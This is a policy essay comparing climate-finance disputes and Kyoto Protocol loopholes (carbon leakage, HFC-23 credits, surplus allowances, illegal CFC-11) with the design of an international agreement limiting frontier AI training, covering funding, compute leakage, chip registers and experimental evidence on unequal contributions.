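Climate negotiators started from a total instead of a list of costs. At Copenhagen in 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) reports that they first exceeded that amount in 2022, with $115.9 billion, and reached $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024.

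Governments still disagree about whether the developed countries kept this promise. A UNFCCC summary prepared for COP30 recorded "divergent views" on whether they had met the goal by 2022, and noted that the parties had no agreed accounting method and no definition of climate finance. A year later, the unadopted Antalya draft said they had surpassed the goal and welcomed this.

One dispute is about the private money in the OECD's climate finance total. The OECD counts private investment that public action helped to bring in, which rose by $7.6 billion in 2024 to $30.5 billion. Without it, the total fell from about $109.9 billion to $106.2 billion, so all of that year's increase came from private investors. In *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans*, Eurodad complains that growth has come from private finance and development banks and not from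 governments' direct aid.

Loans cause another dispute because they are counted at their full face value. Suppose a country that would otherwise borrow at 5 per cent receives a $100 million loan at 3 per cent, repayable after ten years. The borrower would save $2 million a year, worth about $15 million today, but the lender would report $100 million. Loans still make up most public climate finance, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*, and low-income countries received only 7 per cent of the total.

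The ozone fund avoids most of this because one committee approves each grant and can see whether the money went out. It also handles far smaller sums, and the extra cost of a refrigerator without HFCs is much easier to define than that of a sea wall or a new electricity grid.

In Baku in November 2024 governments set the next goal, which is also a round number. Developed countries are to lead in mobilising $300 billion a year by 2035, inside a wider call for $1.3 trillion a year from all public and private sources. Thwaites (2026), in *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31*, describes current funding as a long way short of both. Getting from $136.7 billion to $300 billion in eleven years takes growth of about 7.4 per cent a year. In 2024 the OECD total grew by 2.9 per cent, and at that rate it would reach only about $188 billion by 2035. (The comparison is rough, since governments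 can count more of the development banks' lending towards the new goal.)

### Whether China and the Gulf states should pay

China, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are outside Annex II, so they have no duty to pay. Before Baku, developed countries pressed for a wider group of contributors. The final text only encouraged developing countries to contribute voluntarily.

Some of them already pay. China said in Baku that it had provided and mobilised about $24.5 billion for other developing countries since 2016, and the Emirates pledged $100 million to a new climate disaster fund in 2023. They mainly object to being obliged to pay. A government with a duty to pay has to accept other governments' questions about how much it gives and how it counts the money, and the duty would also weaken China's claim to be a developing country.

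The next two conferences did not settle the matter. At COP30 in Belém, governments agreed to aim to triple adaptation finance, the money for coping with the effects of warming, but did not specify the starting figure. IIED's *Putting pledges into practice* reports that the multilateral climate funds referred to the Baku goal without acting on it, and that the United States had withdrawn support it had already promised.

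At COP31 in Antalya, negotiators cut a text on climate finance from eleven pages to two. The earlier version had 123 sets of square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. Carbon Brief's *NEW* (2026), a note posted during the talks, reports that the cuts removed both sides' main demands. Developing countries had wanted "burden sharing", which would divide the bill among developed countries, while developed countries had wanted a wider group of contributors. An adaptation target of $120 billion a year by 2035 was also gone. The remaining text was mostly a schedule of submissions and reports for 2027 and 2028.

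The parties did adopt a decision on this work programme, which Chatterjee and Kung list among several weak outcomes. But Stiell (2026), the UN's climate chief, counted it as progress in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, along with support for grants and cheap loans for adaptation in vulnerable countries. Third World Network reports that the board of the Green Climate Fund, the largest fund under the convention, has postponed a decision on its policy for contributions until its first meeting of 2027.

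Giving recipients votes does not by itself raise money. The Fund for responding to Loss and Damage, the disaster fund to which the Emirates pledged, has 14 board members from developing countries and 12 from developed ones. Climate Funds Update (2026) puts the fund's total pledges at $817 million, of which donors added only $16 million in 2025. The ozone fund gives developing and developed countries equal votes and also assesses the share each donor owes.

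The dispute over China would arise as soon as an AI fund was set up, since China could plausibly be a donor or a recipient. If shares of the world's computing power determined who paid, China could contribute as a large AI power without giving up its developing-country status.

### Money, computing and training on offer for AI

The plan for a global AI fund began with *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech* quotes Wendy Hall, a computer scientist and member of the body, warning that without such a fund "we risk going down the same route as we did with climate change". She meant that rich countries had dealt with climate change themselves and left the South without the means to do so.

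*Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres, sorts countries into five tiers, from tier 0, where power is unreliable and there is hardly any computing or expertise, to tier 4, where countries train their own large models. Private investors rarely lend to countries in the bottom two tiers, so the proposed fund would start with them. It would need an initial $1–3 billion to help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. These countries would get basic computing, data, skills, models they can adapt, and a national AI strategy. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

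Most of the money would come from voluntary gifts by governments and foundations. The report also suggests that large technology platforms donate 0.01–0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower rate. Other options include bonds backed by donors' long-term pledges, which vaccine programmes have used, and cancelling debts in return for spending on AI.

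The sums are small for an individual country. The UN classes 92 states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. If they shared $3 billion equally, each would get about $33 million. Some announcements are larger, such as a $60 billion African fund that a summit resolved to create in 2025, but the report warns that several of these do not identify who will pay.

Progress on the fund has been slow. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports that Guterres asked for the money in New Delhi in February 2026. Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports that in July he was still promising to present recommendations soon. His term ends on 31 December. The UN runs a Digital Cooperation Fund with a section for AI governance, but the annual report by Hassfurter, Lau and Karalasingam (2026) shows that this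 section supports the Geneva dialogue and the UN's scientific panel rather than equipping poor countries.

Shared computing has advanced further outside the UN. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) cites the EU's plan to pool computing, a Brazilian plan that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African "AI factory" initiative that prices its services in local currencies. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) proposes a global AI hub modelled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network, which gives developing countries technical advice on request.

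China also offers developing countries help with AI but, as in climate finance, does not accept a duty to provide it. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building, and that September China announced an action plan that included ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. China is also among more than 20 countries that have nominated centres for a UN-supported training network. Its largest contribution may be its open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt without permission from the Chinese or US government.

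### From "voluntary" to "shall"

In Geneva the Group of 77 asked for "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI, a striking phrase from countries that have spent three decades citing the "shall" in Article 4.3 of the climate convention. The wording comes from the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement of September 2024, which asked the Secretary-General to develop such options. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the compact, marks the milestone as completed because the report has been submitted, though no money had to be raised.

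The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) is firmer about technology than about money. It asks governments to mandate technology transfer and to set up the proposed fund.

The language may be mild simply because there are no binding AI duties to trade for money. Article 4.3 was part of a bargain in which developing countries accepted duties, and the ozone fund was created in return for their joining. Anyone drafting binding AI duties can expect a demand for binding finance in return, and will do better to prepare a clause in advance than to improvise a figure at the end of negotiations.

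Using "shall" in that clause would not be enough. Article 4.3 uses it but sets no amount and no share for any payer, so the parties were left to argue about both. The ozone treaty adds a list of eligible costs, a percentage for each donor and a fixed date for the next refill. An AI fund could copy all three and have equal numbers of donors and recipients on its board. The Secretary-General's report proposes a much weaker arrangement, a steering committee of donors, UN bodies and other stakeholders that includes some representatives of recipients.

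The eligible costs of the duties in the common floor are fairly easy to list: inspectors' visits, secure storage for models, incident reporting, and the office that handles all this. If such a fund needed $120 million a year, the same as the new contributions to the ozone fund, and states paid in proportion to their computing power, the United States would pay $90 million and China $18 million. All other states except the poorest would share the remaining $12 million.

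The fund should not compensate lost profits. Nobody can value the profit from a model that a developer has agreed not to train, because the model has no accounts or market, unlike the chemical plants whose lost profits the ozone fund can value. Trying to do so would also give every government a reason to announce ambitious plans so that it could be paid for dropping them.

### Sorting payments by risk

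A country that receives a wind turbine or a CFC-free refrigerator usually does less harm than before, so the payment serves the treaty's purpose even if the recipient breaks its other promises. The HFCs that replaced CFCs were an exception, and the Multilateral Fund now pays factories to convert again. But that mistake took decades to matter, and the second conversion can undo most of it.

Advanced chips and models are different, because equipment that runs a hospital's AI service can also help train a dangerous system. A drafter therefore needs to rank possible payments by the harm a recipient could do with them if it cheated. The table lists them from safest to most dangerous.

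| Payment | Main way it could go wrong | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation staff and training | A developer learns how to pass the tests | Staff can leave, but the skills remain |
| Security for data centres | It also helps to hide an undeclared project | Mostly not |
| Access to finished models on the provider's servers | Hacking, fraud and other misuse | Yes, within minutes |
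| Limited time on shared computers | Users pool small allowances for one large run | Yes |
| Chips | Diversion to secret training, or resale | Only with the holder's cooperation |
| Weights of a dangerous model | Unlimited copying and removal of safeguards | No |

The first two belong in almost any agreement because they help enforce it. Security assistance should come with inspection rights, since a well-guarded building can also be used to hide violations.

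Access to finished models is probably the best value for poor countries. *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Grigorian, 2026) argues that indebted governments have little room for costly AI industrial policies but can still benefit by helping businesses adopt the technology. A treaty could guarantee schools and clinics access at a low price. It should also define when a provider may cut a country off, because the guarantee would be weak if a foreign company could end the service at will.

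Time on shared computers can support training models in local languages without giving anyone the machines. The operator can see how large each job is and stop one that exceeds its allowance. To prevent users from pooling their allowances, the limit would have to apply to the model being trained as well as to each user.

Whether it is acceptable to give countries chips in return for participating depends on how many they receive and where the training limit is set. At 2025 prices, a country's $33 million from the proposed UN fund, spent entirely on chips, would buy about 1,000 H100 processors. Running at full speed, these would take about three years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so they would be of little use for training a frontier model. But they would reach the 10²⁴ ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues in under two weeks. Even a modest gift of chips would therefore need a declared site and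 regular inspection under that ceiling, but little more than registration under a ceiling near today's frontier.

Countries should never receive the weights of a model above the danger threshold in return for participating, because the common floor would forbid anyone to publish them and a thief could steal a government's copy. Helping a country adapt an older, weaker open model adds little risk, because anyone can already download it.

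### Assistance or payment for staying behind

The ozone treaty is the best evidence that funding can answer the charge of containment. Developing countries feared that the rules would keep refrigeration expensive for them. The treaty's fund paid the extra cost, and every UN member state eventually joined. The Group of 77 gave some support to this view in Geneva when it said that success would depend on whether more developing countries gained "access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships". A fund in which developing countries had equal votes would also give them some of the say in decisions they have asked for.

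But a country that gave up CFCs kept its refrigerator factories, because the fund paid to convert them. Cheap access to an American or Chinese model is more like importing refrigerators. In the same speech, the Group of 77 predicted that the next divide would be about the capacity to shape technology, and the co-chairs of the Geneva meeting noted the need for capacity and "not access alone", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Secretary-General's report warns that countries could become mere consumers of AI designed elsewhere. If a treaty offered only subscriptions to foreign models, a government could reasonably see them as payment for staying behind.

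Donor generosity is only part of the difficulty, because the safest forms of support in the table do the least to close the gap with the leaders, while chips and model weights would do the most. States far from the frontier still have many options between these extremes. A country can have a real AI industry without a frontier one, with its own evaluation institute, a data centre well below the threshold, and engineers who adapt open models to its languages.

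If a state lost funding as its computing capacity grew, the fund would reward it for staying small. The text should instead make funding conditional on keeping to the limits that bind every party, and use a state's income to decide when it no longer needs aid.

None of this would do much for China, which is rich enough to be one of the payers. China lacks advanced chips, which are near the dangerous end of the table. The United States, as the leading state, could promise to sell it chips up to a fixed total, for use at declared and inspected sites. These sales would make an equal ceiling on training worth more to China. They would also leave China with more chips if the agreement collapsed, so the United States would have to judge whether inspection was good enough to justify the sale.

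## Finding the loopholes that unequal duties open

Companies in states with strict duties can profit from the lighter duties of other states. They can move production there or buy credits for emissions cuts that never took place. The governments that wrote the Kyoto Protocol's detailed rules foresaw some of these problems and added safeguards, but several of the safeguards failed. An AI agreement with unequal duties would have similar loopholes, and some of them would matter more.

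### Emissions that moved abroad

*Leakage* is the share of a restricted activity that moves to places where nobody restricts it. If a carbon tax closes a steelworks in Germany and a new one opens in Turkey to serve the same customers, German emissions fall but world emissions may not.

Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, looked for leakage in 40 countries that together produce more than 80 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide. They compared the emissions from each country's own territory, which Kyoto's targets cover, with its *carbon footprint*, which adds the emissions from making its imports and subtracts those from making its exports. Most countries with targets ratified the protocol around 2002, so Aichele and Felbermayr compared averages for 1997–2000 and 2004–2007 to see whether these countries had changed more than countries without targets.

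Domestic emissions per person grew by 4 per cent in countries committed to Kyoto targets and 20 per cent in the others. That comparison could overstate Kyoto's effect, because governments that expected their emissions to fall may have been readier to accept targets. Aichele and Felbermayr therefore predicted each country's commitment partly from its membership of the International Criminal Court, which reflects a government's preference for multilateral treaties but should not itself affect emissions.

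After this correction, Aichele and Felbermayr found that commitments had cut domestic emissions to about 7 per cent below what they would otherwise have been, but had not reduced footprints. Net carbon imports, as a share of domestic emissions, rose by about 17 percentage points, or 14 in the version published a year later (Aichele and Felbermayr 2012). If a country's domestic emissions fall but its footprint does not, emissions from imports have offset the whole reduction, and leakage is about 100 per cent. They concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on world emissions.

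Their study of trade between pairs of countries, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2011), supports the same conclusion. Kyoto increased committed countries' carbon imports from uncommitted ones by around 8 per cent and the emission intensity of their imports by about 3 per cent.

Leakage may not have been so complete. The later period ended in 2007, a year before Kyoto's first target year, so any effect came from policies that governments adopted early. China also joined the World Trade Organization at almost the same time as most committed countries ratified Kyoto, and then exported far more to everyone. Aichele and Felbermayr allowed for this, and leaving China out of the sample hardly changed the rise in carbon imports, but the effects of two events that happened together are hard to separate.

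Other methods give lower figures. One simulation cited by Aichele and Felbermayr put leakage at 15 per cent for a low carbon tax and over 25 per cent for a high one. But another produced more than 100 per cent in one scenario, which can happen when production moves to dirtier factories. Aichele and Felbermayr point out that such models are sensitive to their assumptions. Studies of factories in the EU's carbon market have mostly found little or no leakage, but the EU gave exposed industries free allowances and the carbon price was low for years, so few factories had much reason to move. The evidence covers mild policies, and a strict limit on a very profitable activity could cause more leakage than any of them.

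### Training that moves to an exempt host

Suppose a limit cuts frontier training by 100 units in the states that accept it, and 30 units reappear in an exempt state. Leakage is then 30 per cent. If these were units of carbon, 70 per cent of the benefit would remain.

With AI, the result depends on what the limit is for. Suppose the 100 units are ten training runs, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Without the agreement, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6 per cent. If three of the runs move abroad and the other seven never happen, it falls to 3.0 per cent, so about 70 per cent of the benefit remains here too. But if the exempt host requires no precautions and the risk of each run rises to 5 per cent, the three runs carry a combined risk of 14.3 per cent, and the agreement would have made the world less safe.

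The benefit can also disappear altogether. If the aim is that no model anywhere should be able to help someone make a pandemic virus, a single training run that produces such a model after moving to a country with lighter duties defeats that aim. The runs that move are also unlikely to be a random sample, because developers would try hardest to move their most valuable runs, which probably produce the most capable and most dangerous models.

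Developers have already crossed borders to get around export controls. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia carrying suitcases of hard drives to train AI on rented servers with Nvidia chips. American export rules restricted sales of these chips to China but largely did not cover renting them in third countries. The engineers were responding to a chip shortage, but the same method would also work for avoiding a safety limit.

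AI developers can rent servers in an exempt state much more quickly than a manufacturer can move a steelworks. At first, exempt states would have little capacity for relocated training, since all countries except the United States and China together have only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest clusters. This would slow a general exodus but would not stop a single training run, for which one large data centre may be enough. An exemption would also give investors a reason to build more data centres in these states.

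A state with no frontier developers of its own may benefit most from an exemption by letting foreign companies use it. The companies would train their models there, and the state would gain construction jobs and tax revenue. This is an inference, since no state has such an exemption yet, but small states have done well for decades by offering foreigners low taxes or loose shipping rules.

The carbon footprint result also has an AI equivalent. The parties to an agreement could stop training large models at home and import them instead, either by using them over the internet or by downloading the weights. The official count of training runs on their territory would fall steeply, even if their companies and citizens were using the same dangerous models as before.

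### Credits for waste gas

Under Kyoto's clean development mechanism, a project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that it kept out of the air. Each credit allowed a buyer in a state with an emissions target to emit one more tonne, so every credit for a reduction that hadn't happened raised world emissions.

The worst incentives arose in an obscure part of the chemical industry. Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant, also produce a waste gas called HFC-23. The crediting rules counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and it is cheap to destroy. In the mid-2000s, the sums for a typical factory in a developing country were roughly these:

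1. Making 1 kilogram of HCFC-22 produced 0.03 kilograms of HFC-23, which counted as 351 kilograms of carbon dioxide.
2. At €10 a credit, destroying that gas earned €3.51.
3. Destroying it cost about €0.09.
4. The kilogram of HCFC-22 itself sold for about €1.60.

The factory could therefore make more than twice as much from its waste as from its product. A manager had reason to produce refrigerant nobody wanted, or to run the plant badly so that it produced more waste.

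The mechanism's board saw the danger and wrote three safeguards. It excluded new plants, capped the output that could earn credits at past levels, and capped the credited waste at 3 per cent of output, or less if the plant had produced proportionally less waste in the past. But the baseline years for output were 2000 to 2004, when managers could already anticipate credits. Output at participating plants grew by about 50 per cent between 2002 and 2004, compared with a forecast of about 33 per cent for the industry in developing countries, though ordinary demand may explain some of that growth.

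The evidence from later years is stronger, because sometimes the credits stopped while the factories kept running. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch collected the registered plants' monitoring reports and asked the board to change the rules. Its request, *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), shows that most plants produced waste gas at or just above the highest rate that earned credits. Two plants produced much less waste gas per tonne of refrigerant during periods when they had reached their annual cap and could not claim credits. One plant got the rate down to 1.1 per cent. Another made a steady 15–20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached the cap, then cut production or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year.

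Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, proposed basing the credits on an ambitious benchmark for waste gas instead of each plant's own record. The harm to the climate may have been smaller than these cases suggest, because some real cuts earned no credits, possibly enough to offset most of the false cuts that did. The credits were still an expensive way to destroy the gas, since doing so across the developing world would have cost about $31 million a year and buyers were likely to pay hundreds of millions. China taxed its factories' credit revenue at 65 per cent, which gave the government less reason to ban the emissions.

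An AI agreement would have a similar loophole if it let a developer exceed the limit in return for paying for restraint elsewhere. An exempt state could plan training runs just to sell their cancellation. Schneider could propose a benchmark because engineers knew how little waste a good plant produces, but nobody knows how many frontier runs a country would have carried out without the payments. The drafter should therefore allow no credits against the limit on dangerous training.

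### Surplus allowances

Kyoto's targets left Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours with more emissions allowances than they would ever need, because post-Soviet industry had collapsed. Critics called this surplus "hot air" because it came from weak targets rather than any effort to cut emissions.

*Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained* (Kollmuss, 2013) put the surplus at about 13 billion tonnes by the end of the first period. Russia held 5.8 billion tonnes and Ukraine 2.6 billion. Western European countries held some too, partly because of the recession. Countries with new targets could have used the surplus to avoid any further cuts until well after 2020. Shishlov and colleagues estimated that hot air accounted for 2.2 billion of the 2.4 billion tonnes a year by which the participating countries beat their combined target.

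The surplus also disabled a safeguard elsewhere in the protocol. Under a scheme called joint implementation, states with targets could sell credits from projects on their own territory, but had to cancel one of their allowances for each credit. A government that approved a false credit would then have to make a real cut somewhere else, unless it had billions of spare allowances to draw on. Davis (2015), in *Joint Implementation has undermined global climate ambition, study finds*, reports that states with large surpluses issued more than 95 per cent of these credits. In a sample of 60 projects, 73 per cent of the credits came from projects that would probably have gone ahead anyway. Credits for about 600 million tonnes may not have represented real cuts.

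The HFC-23 problem recurred in Russia under this scheme. In 2011 three chemical plants dropped their safeguards and produced more waste gas than ever before. A researcher who studied the scheme told AFP (2015) that four Russian plants had issued 28–33 million excess credits.

In Doha in 2012, governments limited the damage by restricting how states could use their old allowances in the second period. States could keep these allowances, but those without a new target, such as Russia, could not sell them to states that had one. Governments also decided to cancel any new allowances above a state's average emissions for 2008–2010. Ukraine had proposed a target that would have allowed it about 707 million tonnes a year, when it was emitting about 390 million.

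Most governments saw emission allowances as a means of meeting Kyoto targets, not as property, but several of those with a surplus fought to keep it. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan threatened to withdraw over the cancellation rule. Poland had held up an agreement inside the EU for three years to keep its own surplus.

An AI agreement could create surplus training allowances if it based them on data centres that a government has only announced, or on old chips that it no longer runs. If a state has an allowance of 50 units and uses 20, it can sell the other 30 to a frontier developer, and total training rises by 30 units without anyone breaking a rule. Drafters who must use national allowances can make them expire each year and forbid their sale. A ceiling on each training run avoids the problem, because nobody can combine two permissions to train a larger model.

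### Banned chemicals in the air

The illegal production of CFC-11 after 2010 plainly breached the Montreal Protocol. The extra time allowed to developing countries had ended, so differentiated duties did not excuse it.

Scientists noticed the emissions because CFC-11 lasts for decades in the atmosphere and drifts across borders. Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded spikes in the gas, which grew after 2012. Researchers used weather models to trace the polluted air to its source, and estimated that annual emissions from eastern China had increased by about 7,000 tonnes between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. That was 40–60 per cent of the estimated global rise. They could not locate the rest as precisely, and The Conversation (2019) reported that the monitoring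 network had gaps.

The air measurements identified a region but no factories. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reported that dozens of Chinese companies were using CFC-11 to make foam (Reuters, 2018). Laboratory tests commissioned for the EIA later confirmed the chemical in foam samples. EIA investigators also found that inspectors seldom visited foam factories, according to UPI's *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions*.

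Official records had shown little sign of a problem on this scale. *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019) reports that an industry association calculated that Chinese factories had bought enough legal chemicals to account for all the foam they made, and concluded that large-scale use of CFC-11 was impossible. Between 2010 and mid-2018 the authorities found 14 cases involving CFC-11 and seized 84 tonnes, little more than 1 per cent of the extra emissions in a single year.

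China then checked 1,172 companies in the second half of 2018, found CFC-11 in raw materials at ten of them, and destroyed two illegal production sites. The protocol's parties asked their secretariat to consider a response with the Multilateral Fund, a step that made financial penalties possible, according to Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level. The emissions probably did not substantially delay the ozone layer's recovery, although foam from those years may still hold about 100,000 tonnes of the gas.

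AI training leaves nothing in the air that outsiders can sample. Satellites can spot a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are doing. An AI inspectorate that relied on company records could be as badly misled as the foam association was. Even with the air measurements, the extra CFC-11 took about five years to come to light. The ozone layer could withstand that delay, but a secret training run would have finished long before the five years were up.

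### Duties that follow the developer and the data centre

AI training could escape a limit through at least five loopholes. The table gives the evidence for each and a clause that would close it.

| Way round the limit | Evidence | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Build a data centre in an exempt state | Inference from factories under climate policy | The same ceiling at every site |
| Rent servers abroad | Documented for chip export rules | Server owners must identify large customers and report large runs |
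| Train through a foreign subsidiary | Inference | The parent company answers for the run |
| Publish a model's weights from an exempt state | Developers already publish strong models, but no state has an exemption yet | The same release rule for every developer |
| Buy chips before the duty begins | Inference from the HCFC-22 plants' baseline years | One starting date, and a count of chips at signature |

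The Kyoto Protocol counted the emissions inside each state's borders, so a company could improve its country's total by moving abroad. An AI agreement could apply its limit to companies as well as territory, by covering a training run if the developer, its parent company, the data centre or the owner of the chips was based in a member state. If an American company's subsidiary trained a model in a non-member state on chips that a Japanese firm owned, the United States and Japan would both have to stop any run above the ceiling.

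Some shipowners have long registered their vessels in lenient countries. MARPOL, the oil-pollution convention, requires its parties to treat ships from non-member states no more favourably than their own in port, so a tanker owner gains little by registering in a country outside the convention. A state that hosts data centres could likewise treat foreign customers no more favourably than domestic ones.

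Under this approach, two governments may give a company conflicting orders, and a small server company would have to find out who its customers really are. A determined founder could cut all ties to the parties and start again elsewhere, though it would be hard to get enough advanced chips without dealing with a company from one of them. Host governments might also see American rules applied on their soil as another form of containment. Joint enforcement by the host state and an international inspectorate would be easier to defend than enforcement by the United States alone.

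A common floor with no exemptions is simpler because it leaves no lenient party for companies to move to. It protects against weakest-link harm and removes any dispute about whether a subsidiary is really foreign. However, drafters can no longer offer exemptions in negotiations, and poor states lose the income they could have earned as hosts. Assistance with permitted uses of AI could replace some of that income. The floor does not bind states outside the agreement, so it works best alongside duties that follow companies into those states.

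### Border charges and market bans

Governments that accept heavier duties worry that their companies will lose business to rivals in exempt states, and the worry has some basis. Aichele and Felbermayr estimated in *Estimating the Effects of Kyoto on Bilateral Trade Flows Using Matching Econometrics* that Kyoto commitments reduced countries' exports by 13–14 per cent.

The EU's answer is to charge importers for the emissions from making certain goods, including steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. The charge has applied to goods imported since January 2026. Once the EU has fully phased it in, importers will pay about what a European producer would have paid for the same emissions, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. At a carbon price of €80 per tonne, an importer would then owe €160 for a tonne of steel whose production emitted 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If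 the producer had already paid €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the importer would owe €140.

In 2021, before the EU's carbon border charge existed, Brazil, South Africa, India and China objected that such measures are discriminatory and breach CBDR. An Indian steelmaker would pay the European carbon price even though India owes no comparable duty under the Paris Agreement. The EU can reply that its charge depends on how a company made the steel and leaves India's own climate targets alone. That reply is legally reasonable, but the objection has economic force because the charge cancels much of the advantage that a lighter duty would give exports to Europe. Some of the research that Aichele and Felbermayr cite also found that border charges could harm developing economies. The EU could answer part of the complaint by returning the revenue to poorer exporting countries.

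The nearest AI equivalent to a border charge on steel is a ban on selling or running any model trained in breach of the limit. A charge would be the wrong instrument, since paying it does not make a dangerous model safer. Frontier training is so expensive that a company shut out of the American, European and Chinese markets might never recover its costs. But a ban would have little effect on a military project or on a developer that gives its model away. It would also be harder to enforce than the charge on steel, because a model does not have to pass through customs.

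The strength of the CBDR objection to a market ban depends on the rest of the agreement. If the agreement gave Indonesia a higher training limit and the other parties then refused to buy Indonesian models that used the extra allowance, Indonesia could fairly complain that they had taken back what they had granted. If every party has the same limit, a ban on models that exceed it doesn't take away a lighter duty, because no party was given one. States that never joined could still object, and the parties would need to show that they held their own developers to the same rule.

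### Inspection without an air sample

All these remedies depend on someone discovering the breach. The Chinese inspections give an idea of how difficult that is. Suppose inspectors could visit only 100 of the 1,172 companies and chose them at random. They would have about a 59 per cent chance of visiting at least one offender if there were ten, but under 9 per cent if there were only one. For AI, a single offender may be all that matters, so inspectors need some way of knowing where to look.

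Tracking the supply of chips may be the best substitute for the air measurements. A handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones, and with a register that followed each chip from the factory, inspectors would know which buildings could hold a large training run. If 20,000 chips left the factory for Malaysia and inspectors found 15,000, they would have reason to search for the other 5,000. Electricity records and protected channels for whistleblowers would help too. None of these would work as well as air sampling, which needed no permission from China.

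A register also has drawbacks. It would do little about chips sold before it began, and it would have to cover the leading states' own data centres, which host some of the most sensitive military and commercial work. Inspectors could use the list to find a hidden cluster, but a rival government could also use it to target a cyberattack or an export ban. Trailing states would have more reason to trust the register if an international body held the data and the parties could not use that data to decide whom to supply.

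## Testing whether states would sign

No government has yet had to accept or refuse a binding limit on frontier AI, so nobody knows whether unequal duties would persuade more states to sign. The closest evidence comes from laboratory games and opinion surveys, most of them about climate change. It suggests that people accept unequal payments fairly readily, but almost none of it tests whether they would accept unequal limits.

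### Rich and poor players facing one disaster

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues put 240 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund held €120 at the end, players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, the group had a 50 per cent chance of losing everything.

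The computer made the payments for the first three rounds. In equal groups it took €2 a round from every player. In unequal groups it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the "poor" began the real game with €28 and the "rich" with €40. In half the groups of each kind, players could also make two non-binding announcements of how much they planned to pay. The table shows how many groups reached the target.

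| | Without announcements | With announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal groups | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With only ten groups per version, a drop from five successes to two, or a larger one, would happen by chance about one time in six even if inequality made no difference. The evidence that announcements helped unequal groups is somewhat stronger, but it also falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

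The payoffs make the result more believable than the counts do. After the third round, every group still needed €84, or €2 per player in each remaining round. If everyone pays that, a rich player ends with €26 and a poor one with €14. If nobody pays, the gamble is worth €20 on average to a rich player and €14 to a poor one. Under an equal rule, a poor player therefore gains nothing on average by cooperating. But if each rich player pays €20 over the remaining rounds and each poor player pays €8, the group reaches its target and everyone ends with €20. That is €6 more than the gamble is worth to a poor player and the same as it is worth to a rich one.

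Successful groups came close to this split. In the unequal groups that failed, the rich had paid €12.83 each by the end and the poor €18.17. Rich players also gave more in the first free round in groups that went on to succeed, averaging €3.17, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the poor but only 62 per cent of the rich agreed that the rich should pay more.

This is a good argument for CBDR where contributions add up, because an extra €2 from a rich player counts the same as €2 from a poor one. A leading state's restraint cannot offset a follower's dangerous training in the same way. The game therefore supports unequal payments and early action by the leader, but not unequal ceilings.

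A larger version of the game, with 57 groups, gave rich players twice as much money as poor ones and raised the chance of loss to 90 per cent. Some groups also had to collect €60 by the halfway point or risk smaller losses along the way. Nearly all the mixed groups of rich and poor players met that early target, and the rich gave more than they did when playing among themselves. But only about two-thirds of these groups reached the final target, compared with about 60 per cent of mixed groups without an early target. In the later experiment *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, groups that faced losses along the way also did no better in the end than groups that didn't. An early deadline may therefore lead the rich to give more without making groups much more likely to reach the final target.

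The rich do not always make up the difference either. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, poorer players contributed more than richer ones, sometimes twice as much. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, richer players mostly gave more money but a smaller share of what they had.

Letting players pay one another seems to help. Researchers writing for the Frankfurt School ran a climate game with almost 1,000 people and found that groups were over 20 percentage points more likely to avoid the disaster when players could redistribute money. The rich paid the poor, who were better placed to cut emissions, and even the rich ended up better off. The Multilateral Fund works in roughly this way, and an AI agreement could fund inspections and security similarly.

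### How far a student resembles a government

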